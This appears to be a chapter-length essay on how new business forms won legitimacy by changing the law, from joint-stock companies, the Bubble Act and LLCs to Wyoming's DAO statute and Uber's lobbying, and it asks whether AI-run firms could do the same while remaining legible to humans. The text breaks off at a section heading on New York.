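# How new kinds of company win acceptance by changing the law, and whether AI-run firms could do the same

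## Two ways to become accepted: following the rules and changing them

Organizational legitimacy is the general belief that an organization's existence and conduct are proper within a society's rules and values. Bakeries already have it, so banks open accounts for them, landlords rent to them, and nobody asks whether they should exist. A new kind of organization has to earn it. It can conform by adopting the structures and practices that regulators, business partners and the public already accept, or it can try to change the rules to fit it. Joint-stock companies, ride-hailing firms, home-sharing sites and cryptocurrency exchanges all used the second method to some degree. Businesses run by AI agents may try it next.

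### Why new kinds of organization start without legitimacy

Most management scholars take their definition of legitimacy from the sociologist Mark Suchman. His *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defines it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that what an entity does is desirable, proper or appropriate by a society's shared norms, values, beliefs and definitions. It comes in three forms. Legitimacy is pragmatic when the audience benefits from the organization, moral when the audience approves of it, and cognitive when people find it comprehensible or take it for granted. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) keeps most of this definition but drops "desirable" to avoid confusing legitimacy with status or reputation. It also treats the law as a separate criterion, so a firm can do well by one criterion and badly by another, as when users love a service that the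 law forbids.

Acceptance can affect whether people buy from an organization and whether it survives. Deephouse and colleagues give the example of gamblers who happily buy a state lottery ticket but would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds. They also cite studies of Toronto non-profits in which endorsements and ties to other organizations made the non-profits more likely to survive.

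In 1994 the management scholars Howard Aldrich and Marlene Fiol divided legitimation into two types, and a new kind of organization starts short of both. Cognitive legitimation is the spread of knowledge about a venture. Sociopolitical legitimation is the process by which officials, opinion leaders and the public come to accept the venture as right under existing norms and laws. The law sorts businesses into categories such as taxi firm, hotel or bank, each with its own license and inspector, and a firm that fits none of them may be unable to get a license even if it wants one. Potential partners also know little about such a firm. An insurer that has covered a thousand hotels knows what goes wrong in hotels, but nobody has that experience with the first firm of a new kind, so a partner's caution may reflect a lack of information rather than prejudice.

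Deephouse and colleagues sort organizations into four states: accepted (nobody has recently asked whether the organization is legitimate), proper (somebody has asked and decided that it is), debated and illegitimate. A new kind of organization tends to be debated, but they expect few to stay that way for long, because people prefer to settle such questions.

### Conformity, and what it leaves out

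The classic account of conformity is *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), in which the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three pressures that make organizations in the same field grow alike. Governments and powerful partners demand certain structures, organizations that are unsure what to do copy others that seem successful, and professionals with the same training carry the same ideas from employer to employer. Growing alike may not make organizations more efficient, but it makes them recognizable. A 1996 study, which Deephouse and colleagues cite, found that commercial banks that resembled their peers had more legitimacy with regulators and the public.

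For a newcomer, conforming often means describing what it does in existing terms and accepting the obligations that come with them, which can be expensive. A ride-hailing company that bought a taxi license for every car would have had no legal problem, but the expense would have left it without much of a business.

Legitimacy theory has always allowed for organizations that change the rules as well as those that follow them. Suchman listed three strategies: conforming, selecting a friendlier audience, and manipulating the environment. Deephouse and colleagues likewise distinguish gaining legitimacy under existing standards from "institutionally innovating", which means trying to create new ones. Early car makers did a little of this when they entered endurance races, since each car that finished strengthened the case for cars in general. Still, management research has mostly looked at what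 people think of an organization. Scherer, Palazzo and Seidl (2013), in *Legitimacy Strategies in a Globalized World*, give three common responses to a legitimacy problem: adapt to expectations, manipulate perceptions, or debate the critics. Changing the law is not among them, and is covered instead by legal scholars.

### Regulatory entrepreneurship

The law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry supplied the missing account in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry 2017), which defines its subject as pursuing a business for which changing the law is "a significant part of the business plan". Their earlier draft (Barry and Pollman 2016) said "entering" instead of pursuing. "Pursuing" better fits a case like Federal Express, which the draft called a border case. The company opened in 1971 under the existing rules for air cargo, found them unworkable, and began lobbying hard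 for deregulation only in 1976.

The definition of a regulatory entrepreneur applies to a line of business, not a whole company, so Google was one in self-driving cars but not in search. The legal change can also be informal. Barry and Pollman regard a regulator's credible promise not to enforce a rule as functionally just as good for the firm as repeal. They admit that the difference between a regulatory entrepreneur and any other firm with a legal problem is a matter of degree.

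Ordinary lobbying is mostly defensive. American car makers fought fuel-efficiency rules for decades, but they were not founded on a plan to change the law. Tesla came closer to this, because its founders decided early on to sell directly to drivers, which many states prohibited to protect independent dealers. Those laws had stood for more than fifty years, and the big manufacturers had tried and failed to weaken them. Tesla won exceptions in several states, though dealers blocked it in others. Regulatory entrepreneurs also often do best by attracting as much public attention as possible, while conventional lobbyists want quiet access to officials.

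Regulatory arbitrage is the other related strategy, and it is more easily confused with changing the law. A firm engaged in arbitrage takes the law as given and rearranges itself to exploit a gap. *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman 2019) mentions the internet radio company Pandora, which bought an ordinary broadcast station so that it could claim a different legal category and pay lower music royalties without changing the royalty rules. A firm can do both: on Pollman's reading, Uber arbitraged employment law and set out to change transport law. Arbitrage stops working when a business needs to operate everywhere and the rules are hostile nearly everywhere. Omari Simmons, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2018, warned that the distinction can blur in practice. It still matters because an AI-run business that fits itself into an existing legal form is doing something different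 from one whose backers ask for a new form.

### The three tactics

The first tactic is to operate in a legal gray area, where existing law neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids the activity, and to ask forgiveness later. Gray areas arise partly because law lags technology, but firms also help create them. When the broad words of an old statute seem to cover the new business, the firm replies that legislators could not have had it in mind because it did not exist. This reading of the law gives the firm time, and Barry and Pollman write that whether it is correct is "not a first-order concern" when the firm enters a market.

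The firm spends that time growing too big to ban, by gaining so many users or dependents that a ban would do officials more political harm than they will accept. This protection explains some losses that otherwise look foolish as business. DraftKings and FanDuel, two companies that ran fantasy sports contests for money, each spent more than $100 million on television advertising and returned much of their revenue as prizes. By October 2015 they were operating in 45 states. When New York's attorney general ordered them to stop that November, DraftKings promptly invoked its more than half a million customers in the state.

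Another method is user mobilization, in which a firm organizes its customers or suppliers to press officials on its behalf. FanDuel collected over 145,000 signatures for a petition in two weeks. The two companies later paid millions to settle investigations, and their users helped them secure legislation that let them operate, as Pollman and Barry recount in a summary of *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* for Oxford's law faculty blog. They add that politicians usually work with existing groups, while these firms organize people who had never thought of themselves as a group. Riders and fantasy-sports players, for example, had no lobby before. It is doubtful that the result should be called a grassroots movement, since companies started it.

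Companies that take this approach still use conventional lobbying. Tesla, for example, spent over half a million dollars a year on lobbyists in Texas alone. Scholars disagree about whether the whole approach is acceptable. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) describes it as a neglected chance for democratic feedback.

### The conditions that favor it

Pollman and Barry group the nine favorable conditions under the business, the law and the type of company.

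1. The business is scalable. It can add users quickly and at little extra cost, as a software company can and an advertising agency, with its custom work for each client, cannot.
2. It is connected to its users. They deal with it often, through a channel that can also carry a political message, and it knows enough about them to direct each one to the right legislator.
3. It has mass appeal, ideally across incomes. Research that Barry and Pollman cite found US policy likeliest to change when high earners wanted the change, but a driver behind on the mortgage makes a better advertisement.
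4. It has money, or investors who expect large profits eventually and will fund years of losses until then.
5. The penalties are light. A company can treat a civil fine as a cost of doing business. Prison is another matter, and where unlicensed money transfer is a felony, mobile-payment firms have been noticeably more careful.
6. The rules are state or local. These are cheaper to fight over and quicker to change, and a firm can start in the friendliest place and survive a defeat elsewhere.
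7. Politicians decide, and not judges. An army of users means little to a judge with life tenure.
8. The rules are unpopular to begin with.
9. The firm is a startup, with no profitable and lawful older business to put at risk.

The evidence from failures is clearest for conditions 6 and 7. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, faced federal copyright law in federal court. It lobbied Congress and the communications regulator, lost in the Supreme Court in 2014 and went bankrupt. Exceptions include the makers of video recorders, who won their own copyright case in the Supreme Court in 1984, and Federal Express, which got its federal deregulation in 1977, only a year after it began to push for it. Federal Express was lucky, though, because its largest competitor switched sides and the head of its own regulator turned out to be an ally.

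Good conditions don't guarantee success either. ResponsibleOhio, a group that wanted to legalize marijuana in Ohio, spent over $20 million on a failed ballot initiative that would have reserved the right to grow the crop for its own backers. Pollman and Barry based their list of conditions on prominent companies rather than on every attempt, so it is better for describing what successful companies have had in common than for predicting which ones will succeed.

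Changing the law can also gain a firm less than it seems to. New Jersey's 2015 law let Tesla open up to four sales outlets, but it covered only makers of zero-emission cars that held a state license before 2014, which in effect meant Tesla. A start-up with a cheap, efficient gasoline car would have gained nothing. Legal permission also does not guarantee public acceptance. Pollman borrows the term "social license" for the approval that a business needs from the people it affects, and a firm can lose that approval while its permits are still in order.

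### AI-run firms and human legibility

An AI agent is software, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions such as sending messages, placing orders or moving money. An AI-run firm is a business in which such agents make the day-to-day decisions, whether or not a person owns it. In an online bicycle parts shop, for example, one agent might pick the stock, another set the prices, and a third answer complaints and pay suppliers. The shop would be an AI-run firm if its owner only glanced at the balance once a month, and also if the owner had died or walked away and the agents kept trading.

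A firm is human-legible if people outside it can see what it does, find who answers for it and correct it. Suppose the shop sells a batch of brake cables that snap. If the shop is legible, an injured cyclist can learn how it chose that supplier and identify a person or an insured company to sue, and a regulator can order a recall that is carried out. If the shop is illegible, records may well exist, but they run to millions of messages between agents. The registered address is a mailbox, and nobody who opens the recall order there has the power to carry it out.

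Whether AI manages a firm does not determine which of these shops it resembles. Someone could design an AI-run firm with readable records, a responsible person and a working off switch, and plenty of firms with human managers hide behind chains of shell companies. The closest concept to legibility in the older theory is Suchman's cognitive legitimacy, which covers both being comprehensible and being taken for granted. Something can be taken for granted without being understood. Few people could explain how a card payment clears, for example, but they accept it because it has always worked.

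To follow existing rules, an AI-run firm would largely have to become legible to humans, because most business rules assume that a person signs the contracts, keeps the books and appears in court. Through regulatory entrepreneurship, a firm instead tries to change the law to fit how it already operates. Earlier companies that did this were still run by people, whom a legislature could question and a prosecutor could charge. Could AI-run firms win acceptance by changing the rules without becoming legible to humans?

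## Joint-stock companies: from the Bubble Act to the limited liability company

In a joint-stock company, many investors pool their money and hold shares that they can sell. Most large businesses now take this form, and few people question whether it should exist. In 1600 it was a novelty. An English company of this kind needed a charter, a legal grant that made it an entity in its own right, and at first charters came mostly from the Crown. By the 1890s a London bootmaker could create a company by registering it, with his wife and children as the other shareholders. The change took almost three centuries, and for about one of those centuries the law formally prohibited the usual way of operating without a charter.

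### Paying for a charter

Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600. The charter made it "one body corporate and politic", able to own land and go to court in its own name, and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Early business charters usually included a monopoly, as the law professor John Morley writes in *The Common Law Corporation* (2016), and would-be competitors resented them.

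The Company had to keep paying for its privileges. In *East Indian Monopoly and Limited Access in England*, the economist Dan Bogart describes how kings and parliaments let rival traders into the market and made the Company lend them money to keep its monopoly. He explains that these bargains did not hold because governments at war needed loans and taxes too badly to commit to honoring the charter. After the revolution of 1688, the Company borrowed from the public by issuing bonds and lent to the government. The legal historian Ron Harris suggests in *A new understanding of the history of limited liability* (2020) that this relationship may have made the Company too big to fail. The monopoly became secure only in the mid-eighteenth century, and it ended in 1813.

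The Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602 and recently used as a comparison in Argentina's debate about AI-run companies, also had the backing of its state. But officials knew whom to hold responsible. When one of the company's local chambers postponed paying import duties in 1611, tax collectors threatened the directors with prison instead of going after the company's property.

Two English insurance companies paid for their charters more directly. In 1718 the Attorney General advised against a charter for a marine insurance company. Lord Onslow's promoters then acquired the charters of two old mining companies and in March 1719 began insuring ships under them. This early attempt to work in a legal gray area lasted about two months before the Attorney General called the use of the charters "unwarrantable". The directors admitted the mistake and in January 1720 asked for a charter of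 their own. They and a rival group, the London Assurance, each offered £300,000 toward George I's debts. The king encouraged the House of Commons to agree, and by the end of June both companies had their charters.

### The Bubble Act

The statute that authorized the two insurance charters also banned most other new companies. It became law on June 11, 1720, and people later called it the Bubble Act. Parliament's 1825 *Repeal of the Bubble Act* lists the prohibitions. Nobody could act as a corporation or issue transferable shares without a charter or an Act of Parliament, and nobody could use an old charter for a new purpose, as Onslow had done. Offenders faced the penalties for a public nuisance and further penalties. A merchant whose trade suffered could sue for triple damages. A broker who dealt in the forbidden shares lost the right to work as a broker and owed £500, half of which went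 to the informer.

Parliament passed the Bubble Act before share prices peaked, so the Act was not a response to the bursting of the South Sea Bubble, as a popular account claims. In 1720 the South Sea Company, founded in 1711 to reduce the cost of the national debt, was carrying out a huge scheme to convert government debt into its own shares. It needed investors' money for this, and dozens of new companies were competing for the same money. In *The Bubble Act*, Harris (1994) found direct evidence in contemporary sources that the Company helped bring about the Act, and he concludes that it was special-interest legislation. Some of the officials who helped make laws for the Company also held its shares, which it had let them buy cheaply, often for little or no money down. In this case, firms that already had privileges changed the law to keep newcomers out.

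Humphry Morice, one of those newcomers, wanted to raise money from the public for a slave-trading company in the summer of 1720. According to *Mr Morice is said to appear at the head*, he asked five of London's best-known legal experts to find loopholes in the new Act. They suggested several ways to structure a company after the ban, but none saved his plan, and he soon let it lapse. Lawyers took decades more to produce a structure that worked.

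### Companies without charters

That structure relied on the trust, a much older device. In a trust, one person, the trustee, legally owns property but must use it for the benefit of others. By the mid-fifteenth century, English courts had largely settled that a trustee's personal creditors could not take trust property. Morley points out that the trust gave a business much of what incorporation would have, since the business's property belonged to a legal owner separate from the investors.

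His earliest example comes from around 1700. Thomas Houghton leased a water supply from the City of London, planning to sell the water to homes and businesses. He assigned the lease to four trustees, who divided the profits into 900 shares and sold them at £10 each. The buyers were in practice shareholders, though the law treated them as beneficiaries of a trust. The City had promised nineteen tons of water an hour, but its new pipe delivered six. The trustees stopped paying rent, and the City sued. According to the case reports, there were too many shareholders to bring them all to court.

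After 1720, lawyers built on this to create the deed-of-settlement company. Trustees held the assets under a deed, managers ran the business, and investors could transfer their interests. The historian Frederic Maitland, whom Morley quotes, said in 1902 that with trusts "we made corporations without troubling king or parliament". Insurance companies of this kind wrote clauses into their policies to limit what a customer could claim from shareholders. These clauses did not limit claims from people who had signed no contract, such as accident victims.

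Historians disagree about how good a substitute the trust was for incorporation, and so about how much the Bubble Act held business back. The traditional view is that it did great harm. The Insolvency Service's *History of Companies in the British isles*, an official manual, gives the damage to trade and industry as the reason for the Act's repeal. Harris thinks the Act had limited legal and economic effects, but he argues in *Industrializing English Law* that the unincorporated company was not a good alternative to incorporation because it could not offer most of a corporation's features. Morley replies, citing English and American case reports, that the trust did nearly everything the corporation did, at lower cost. *The Foundations of Shareholder Capitalism* (2025) is closer to Harris on this point. Courts went on treating the shareholders as partners who owed the company's debts, and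 a company that was not a legal person had trouble suing anyone.

Officials almost never enforced the Act in the eighteenth century, but it could still have had an effect, because a law can deter people whom nobody prosecutes, as it did Morice. Morley cites more useful evidence from company records. Mark Freeman, Robin Pearson and James Taylor identified about 1,400 joint-stock companies formed in Britain and Ireland between 1720 and 1844 and studied 514 of them closely. Of the 73 that dated from the eighteenth century, 17 (just under a quarter) were unincorporated, compared with nearly half of the later ones. Almost all the unincorporated companies used trustees. The ban seems to have weakened as lawyers learned to avoid it, although the mix of industries was also changing. Canal builders, who dominated the eighteenth-century boom, had to go to Parliament anyway for powers to take land,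 and they obtained 122 Acts of incorporation in the decades after 1766.

The Court of King's Bench revived the Act in 1808 by threatening to hold a promoter liable under it. Businesspeople were angry, and Parliament repealed the ban in 1825. Harris (1997), in *Political economy, interest groups, legal institutions*, finds that public benefit alone cannot explain the repeal and that any explanation must include both interest groups and the habits of judges.

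The repeal of the Bubble Act did not make unincorporated companies clearly lawful. Parliament left their status to the common law, and in the same year the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, suggested from the bench that the common law might forbid them too. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Company Law Historical*, the companies were no longer formally illegal, but their validity remained uncertain until 1843. Parliament also now allowed the Crown to grant charters that left members liable for some or all of a company's debts. The Attorney General hoped this would make officials more willing to grant charters.

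### The 1844 bargain

Britain had two large waves of company formation in the twenty years after 1824, and both ended in crashes. A parliamentary committee found that many of the new companies were fraudulent or failing. Its report had sections titled "The Modes of Deception Adopted" and "The Amount and Distribution of Plunder". By then a ban would have been hard to enforce. The first official count, in 1845, found 966 companies in England with more than 25 shareholders. Only 84 were definitely corporations, and Morley thinks the other 882 were probably trusts.

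Parliament responded with the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which let a company incorporate by registering with a new official, the Registrar of Joint-Stock Companies. The state thereby agreed to recognize joint-stock companies in general, on condition that outsiders could find out who ran them. A company had to disclose the names of its directors and subscribers and the contents of its deed, appoint an auditor, and report regularly on its operations and on changes among its shareholders. Registration was compulsory for new companies with tradable shares or more than 25 members.

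A second Act that year let creditors have an insolvent company wound up and collect what it owed from its shareholders. Until then this had been nearly impossible. The York Buildings Company speculated heavily in 1720 and was in financial trouble ever after, but its creditors could not have it wound up, and it survived until Parliament passed an Act to dissolve it in 1829.

The 1844 Act let existing companies stay as they were if they filed a name, an address and a line of business. Morley found that only four of the 882 chose to incorporate, and he infers that incorporation was not worth much. That is a fair inference about what the Act offered, but the Act did not include limited liability, under which owners can lose their investment without owing the company's debts. If a company with working arrangements had incorporated, it would have had to pay for an auditor and open its books, and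 its shareholders would still have owed its debts.

Some later companies also got around the rules by organising as trusts. Parliament's 1862 Act required any business with more than twenty members to register. In a series of cases in the 1870s and 1880s, judges decided that only a trust's trustees counted towards this limit, not its shareholders. A trust with hundreds of investors and a handful of trustees therefore did not have to register.

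### Limited liability and the bootmaker

England introduced general limited liability in 1855. The timing has puzzled historians, as Julia Chaplin notes in *The origins of the 1855/6 introduction of general limited liability in England* (2016). The Limited Liability Act offered limited liability to registered companies with at least 25 members if they put the word "Limited" in their names to warn anyone who dealt with them. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1856 replaced that Act with simpler rules and cut the minimum to seven members.

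Harris argues that historians have made too much of these dates, because companies could still choose how much their shareholders would owe. If a company had collected only £20 on a £100 share when it failed, its creditors could demand the other £80 from the shareholder. Shares like this were common, and as late as 1897 the companies in Harris's sample had collected only 70 percent of their nominal capital on average. In 1879, after the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed, Parliament also allowed banks to add an amount that shareholders would owe only if the bank failed. In 1889 England had 62 banks with this arrangement and 40 with full limited liability. Full protection became the norm for all companies only in the twentieth century.

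The slow spread of limited liability does not seem to have held the economy back. Massachusetts kept shareholders in manufacturing companies liable until 1830 and still had the most advanced corporate economy in the United States. California made shareholders pay their proportionate share of a company's debts until 1931, and it grew faster than most states. Harris adds that nobody has yet measured the effect statistically. Still, companies with thousands of shareholders existed for two centuries before limited liability became standard, so limited liability cannot have been what made them acceptable.

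In *Salomon v Salomon*, the courts also settled whether a company owned almost entirely by one person was legally separate from him. Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business in 1892 to a company he had just formed. He held 20,001 of its 20,007 shares, and his wife and five of their children held one each to make up the required seven members. As part of the price, the company also gave him £10,000 of secured debt, which put him ahead of its ordinary creditors. When the company failed soon afterward, those creditors faced getting nothing, and the liquidator argued that the company was just Salomon under another name. Two lower courts agreed, but the House of Lords unanimously reversed them in November 1896 (reported in 1897). It held that the statute required seven shareholders but did not require them to be independent of each other or to have much at stake. The company was a separate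 person, and Salomon did not owe its debts.

Parliament in 1856 had probably been thinking of groups of investors. Salomon won because the words of the statute covered him, and he needed no campaign to change the law. A statute's plain wording can persuade a judge even where widespread use of a new kind of company may not. Even after the decision, judges may look behind a company that someone has used for fraud or injustice, as the legal scholar Simon Chesterman notes in *From Slaves to Synths* (2026).

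### American states compete for companies

Enterprises that the English organized by private agreement usually had a charter in the United States, according to an American quoted in Robert Wright's *Rise of the Corporation Nation* (2010). New York passed the world's first general incorporation law in 1811, but it covered only manufacturers and limited each company to $100,000 in capital and a life of twenty years. Elsewhere, legislatures mostly went on passing special bills for particular companies, which politicians used to reward their supporters. According to *Economic Crisis, General Laws, and the Mid-Nineteenth-Century Transformation of American Political Economy*, legislatures stopped doing this only after several states defaulted on their debts in the early 1840s and voters revolted. Indiana banned the most common kinds of special bill in 1851, and other states followed.

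Many of the general laws that replaced them capped a company's size, restricted its dividends, and stopped it from owning land or shares in other corporations. Morley finds that American businesses used trusts to avoid such rules well into the 1920s. The great monopolies of the 1880s did the same, which is where the word "antitrust" comes from. Standard Oil, for example, could not simply form a corporation to own its subsidiaries, so it had trustees hold their shares.

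New Jersey's legislature saw an opportunity in this and passed laws in the late 1880s and 1890s that let corporations own shares in other corporations. In 1896 it rewrote the state's whole corporation statute to suit large companies. A company could incorporate in New Jersey without doing business there, as long as it paid a filing fee and an annual tax. Standard Oil reorganized as a New Jersey company in 1899, and United States Steel incorporated there in 1901. By the early 1900s corporations were paying for most of the state's government.

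Delaware copied New Jersey's statute in 1899 and charged less, but it remained a minor competitor for more than a decade. In 1913 Woodrow Wilson, the departing governor of New Jersey, signed antitrust laws that removed much of what had attracted companies to the state, and they began incorporating in Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of these laws within a few years, but the business did not return, and Delaware has been the leading state of incorporation for large American companies ever since.

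Critics have long argued that this competition produces bad law. In 1933 Justice Louis Brandeis called it a race "not of diligence but of laxity". The best-known version of the argument is *Federalism and Corporate Law* (1974) by William Cary, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Managers choose where a company incorporates, so a state that wants the company's fees has reason to please managers at the shareholders' expense. Cary called this a race for the bottom and wanted Congress to set minimum standards.

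Ralph Winter answered in 1977 that investors would notice. If Delaware's law let managers cheat them, they would pay less for shares in Delaware companies, which would then be easier to take over and have more trouble raising money. Managers would therefore look for a state whose law investors liked. In *Law as a Product* (1985), Roberta Romano tested this on companies that had moved between states and found that their share prices tended to rise around the time of the move. She also argued that Delaware's dependence on corporate fees was part of its appeal, because a state that gets much of its income from companies would lose that income if it treated them badly and they left. The East India Company had no such protection when the king needed money for a war.

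Romano's results cast serious doubt on Cary's claim about shareholders. But they cannot show whether creditors, workers or customers lost anything, because a share price would not fall if those groups bore the losses.

### The limited liability company

The limited liability company, or LLC, is the clearest case here of a business form that a single firm asked for. Hamilton Brothers Oil, a Denver exploration company, had worked abroad through a Panamanian type of company that protected all its owners from its debts and that American tax authorities could treat as a partnership. In the United States, it could not get both full protection and partnership taxation. A corporation protected its owners but paid tax on its profits, and the owners paid tax again on their dividends, while a partnership avoided the double tax but left at least one partner liable for its debts.

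The company's advisers drafted a bill for an American version and took it to Alaska, where it failed. They then tried Wyoming, which passed it in 1977 with hardly any opposition. Few legislators had a reason to object, because the bill cost the state nothing, threatened no established industry, and might bring in some filing fees.

For the next eleven years the new form was nearly useless to anyone else, because no state could decide how the federal government would tax it. The Internal Revenue Service tested for four corporate features: limited liability, central management, unlimited life, and shares that owners could freely transfer. A business with three or more of them paid tax as a corporation. Under Wyoming's statute, an LLC could be set up with only the first two. In 1980 the Service proposed to tax any business as a corporation if none of its owners was personally liable, which would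 have defeated the purpose of an LLC. It later withdrew the proposal and studied the matter for years. Florida passed an LLC law in 1982 to attract investment, but no other state followed while the tax question was open.

In 1988 the IRS published Revenue Ruling 88-76, which treated a Wyoming LLC as a partnership. Colorado and Kansas passed LLC laws in 1990. Lawyers and accountants in other states then pressed for similar laws, since their clients could otherwise form an LLC elsewhere, and by 1996 every state had a statute. From 1997 the IRS let most unincorporated businesses choose how to be taxed.

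Hamilton Brothers only partly fits Pollman and Barry's idea of a regulatory entrepreneur. It set out to change the law, but its business was oil, and it would have carried on without the LLC. It also had no public following. The decisive approval came from a federal tax office, on a technical question few voters would have understood.

### Money, scale and imitation

Companies got the quickest results in these cases by paying, but the benefits went mostly to those that paid. The two insurance companies got their charters within six months of asking, in a statute that shut out their competitors. Payments helped companies in general only when a great many companies each paid small amounts regularly, as in New Jersey and Delaware.

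Numbers mattered more for the British unincorporated companies. By the 1840s they outnumbered corporations ten to one among large firms. Parliament was alarmed by fraud, but it regulated new unincorporated companies and left existing ones almost alone. Together they had become too big to ban, though no single company was especially large. Nobody had planned this. Most founders wanted to avoid the law and had no interest in reforming it. LLCs, by contrast, became numerous only after the legal question was settled.

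Imitation made each new form easier to accept because people had seen most of it before. The trust companies offered investors something that looked like a corporate share. Delaware's statute was mostly New Jersey's, and the LLC combined a corporation's protection with a partnership's taxes. Imitation also seems to have saved time. In Britain, 105 years passed between the Bubble Act and its repeal, another 19 before general registration, and 11 more before limited liability. The LLC spread from one state to all 50 in 19 years, and the first 11 were mostly spent waiting for the tax ruling.

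### Wyoming's 2021 law for organizations run by software

In 2021, Wyoming based another new form of company on the LLC, this time for decentralized autonomous organizations, or DAOs. A DAO's members pool money and vote on decisions, usually with digital tokens. Programs called smart contracts, which run on a blockchain, carry out the results. Most DAOs had started without registering anywhere, so a court might treat their members, like investors in an eighteenth-century trust company, as partners and make each of them liable for everything the group owed.

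Under the Wyoming law, which took effect on July 1, 2021, a DAO can register as a special kind of LLC, which gives its members limited liability. Its founding document must explain how far the members manage it and how far software does. The organization needs a registered agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers, and it must put "DAO" or a similar label in its name, much as British companies had to call themselves "Limited". It must also publish an identifier for each smart contract it uses to run itself. If software manages it, people must be able to update that software. A DAO that approves no proposals and takes no action for a year must dissolve.

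These conditions make a DAO easier to find and shut down than an unregistered one. They differ from the terms British companies got in 1844, when the Registrar asked for the directors' names. Wyoming asks for the address of a program and does not require the members' names in the public filing. Someone with a complaint can look up the program and, with enough skill, work out what it does, but may still not learn who can change it. Delaware's 2026 draft bill for an artificial intelligence company raises similar questions about who answers for a firm that software manages.

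## Ride-hailing: Uber and Lyft

Uber and Lyft were ordinary corporations, but they lacked permission to sell rides in private cars whose drivers had no taxi license. Most large American cities capped the number of taxis by issuing a fixed number of permits, called medallions. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen (2018) reports in *Regulating Uber* that the value of a New York medallion fell from about $1.3 million in 2014 to around $250,000 two years later. Ride-hailing companies caused the fall, and by August 2016, 34 states had passed laws for them.

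### San Francisco and a new legal category

Uber opened in San Francisco in July 2010 as UberCab, and at first it only let people book licensed black cars by phone. Within three months, state and city regulators ordered it to stop running a taxi company without a license. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. According to *Design Thinking* (2017), Uber's lawyers then persuaded the state that it was a referral service like Expedia, which refers travelers to airlines.

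Lyft and a smaller rival, Sidecar, went further in the summer of 2012. Their drivers were private individuals using their own cars, and riders paid a suggested donation. Uber soon offered a similar service, UberX, at fares it set itself. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines, sent all three companies cease-and-desist letters and $20,000 citations. In December 2012 it opened a public proceeding to decide what rules should apply, and in 2013 it signed settlements that let them operate while it decided.

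Most of the argument was about what kind of business ride-hailing was. The CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013) summarizes the filings. Sidecar called itself a technology platform for carpooling, which state law exempted. Uber said the commission had no authority over it, partly because a recent state law exempted internet services. Luxor Cab, a San Francisco taxi company, answered that a new way of summoning a car did not change the business. The Highway Patrol considered donations a form of payment.

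The answer would also decide who regulated the companies. California left taxis to cities and counties, but the state regulated "charter-party carriers", which provide prearranged rides. *California adopts car-sharing service regulations* (2013) reported that the commissioners voted unanimously on September 19, 2013, to create a new kind of charter-party carrier, the transportation network company. The category covers any organization that uses an app to connect paying passengers with drivers in their personal vehicles for prearranged rides. Taxi owners had objected that these rides were on demand, not prearranged. By rejecting that argument, the commission kept city taxi regulators from overseeing the companies.

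In exchange, the companies had to follow 28 rules. Each company needed a state permit, though its drivers did not. It had to check drivers' criminal records, train them, inspect their cars on 19 points and ban drugs and alcohol. It also had to carry at least $1 million of insurance per incident, which was stricter than the requirement for limousines, according to a CPUC press release (2013). In January Uber had denied that the commission had any authority over it, but in July, in *CPUC Proposed Decision Paves Path Forward* (2013), it welcomed the draft decision as a long-term framework.

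*Regulating Business Innovation as Policy Disruption* (Biber, Light and colleagues, 2017) lists four ways a regulator can respond to an unfamiliar business: block it, exempt it, apply the old rules or write new ones. California wrote new rules for ride-hailing, and other states borrowed the legal category it created.

### How states overrode cities

American cities get their powers from their states, so a state legislature can override city rules on a subject by reserving that subject to itself, even if the city's voters approved the rules. This is called preemption, and it suited the ride-hailing companies because most of their trouble was in cities. *By the People and for the People* (Wen, Walker and Yue, 2024) counted 130 local bans in 64 cities between 2009 and 2019. *Uber Über Regulation*, however, found that regulators had approved the companies in 77.5 percent of the 40 largest cities.

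Colorado passed the first state law on ride-hailing in 2014. By June 2017, 48 states and the District of Columbia had such laws, though a few dealt only with insurance, according to the Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *Transportation Network Company (TNC) Legislation*. Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues (2018), in *Uber State Interference*, counted 41 states that had taken away some or all of their cities' power to set standards for the companies. They wrote for two groups that campaign for workers, and they plainly dislike Uber, but they drew much of their evidence from lobbying disclosures and officials' emails.

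States usually left cities in charge of airports, traffic and parking, according to OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation Preemption and Employment Status of Drivers*. A few states let cities ban the companies but not regulate them in any other way, so a city council had to choose between an unpopular ban and no local rules. Illinois, by contrast, only stopped its cities from being more lenient than the state.

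Uber and Lyft said they needed uniform state rules because a patchwork of city rules was costly. Borkholder and colleagues doubt this, since Uber's software could reportedly change prices in a single neighborhood every three minutes. They suggest the companies had other reasons to prefer state law. State legislators knew less about taxis than city officials did, and taxi owners and disability groups had more influence at city hall than in the state capitol. In addition, only a state could declare drivers to be independent contractors, who lack most of an employee's rights. In 2015 Alaska's labor department told Uber it had to pay into workers' compensation as an employer. Uber escaped this requirement in 2017, when the legislature passed a law declaring that its drivers were not employees. Half the states had similar provisions by the start of 2018.

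In 2016 Uber had 370 registered lobbyists in 44 states. It wrote or co-wrote the first drafts of ride-hailing bills in Oregon and Ohio, and in Florida the sponsoring senator's staff sent a draft to the company as "our Uber language". Fines did little to slow it. Pennsylvania's utility commission sought $11.3 million for more than 120,000 violations and settled for $3.5 million. In Philadelphia, inspectors booked rides to catch drivers and impound their cars. Uber promised to pay the drivers' costs, and ten months later it had more than 12,000 drivers in the city, though it still had no permission to operate there.

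### New York, 2015 and 2018

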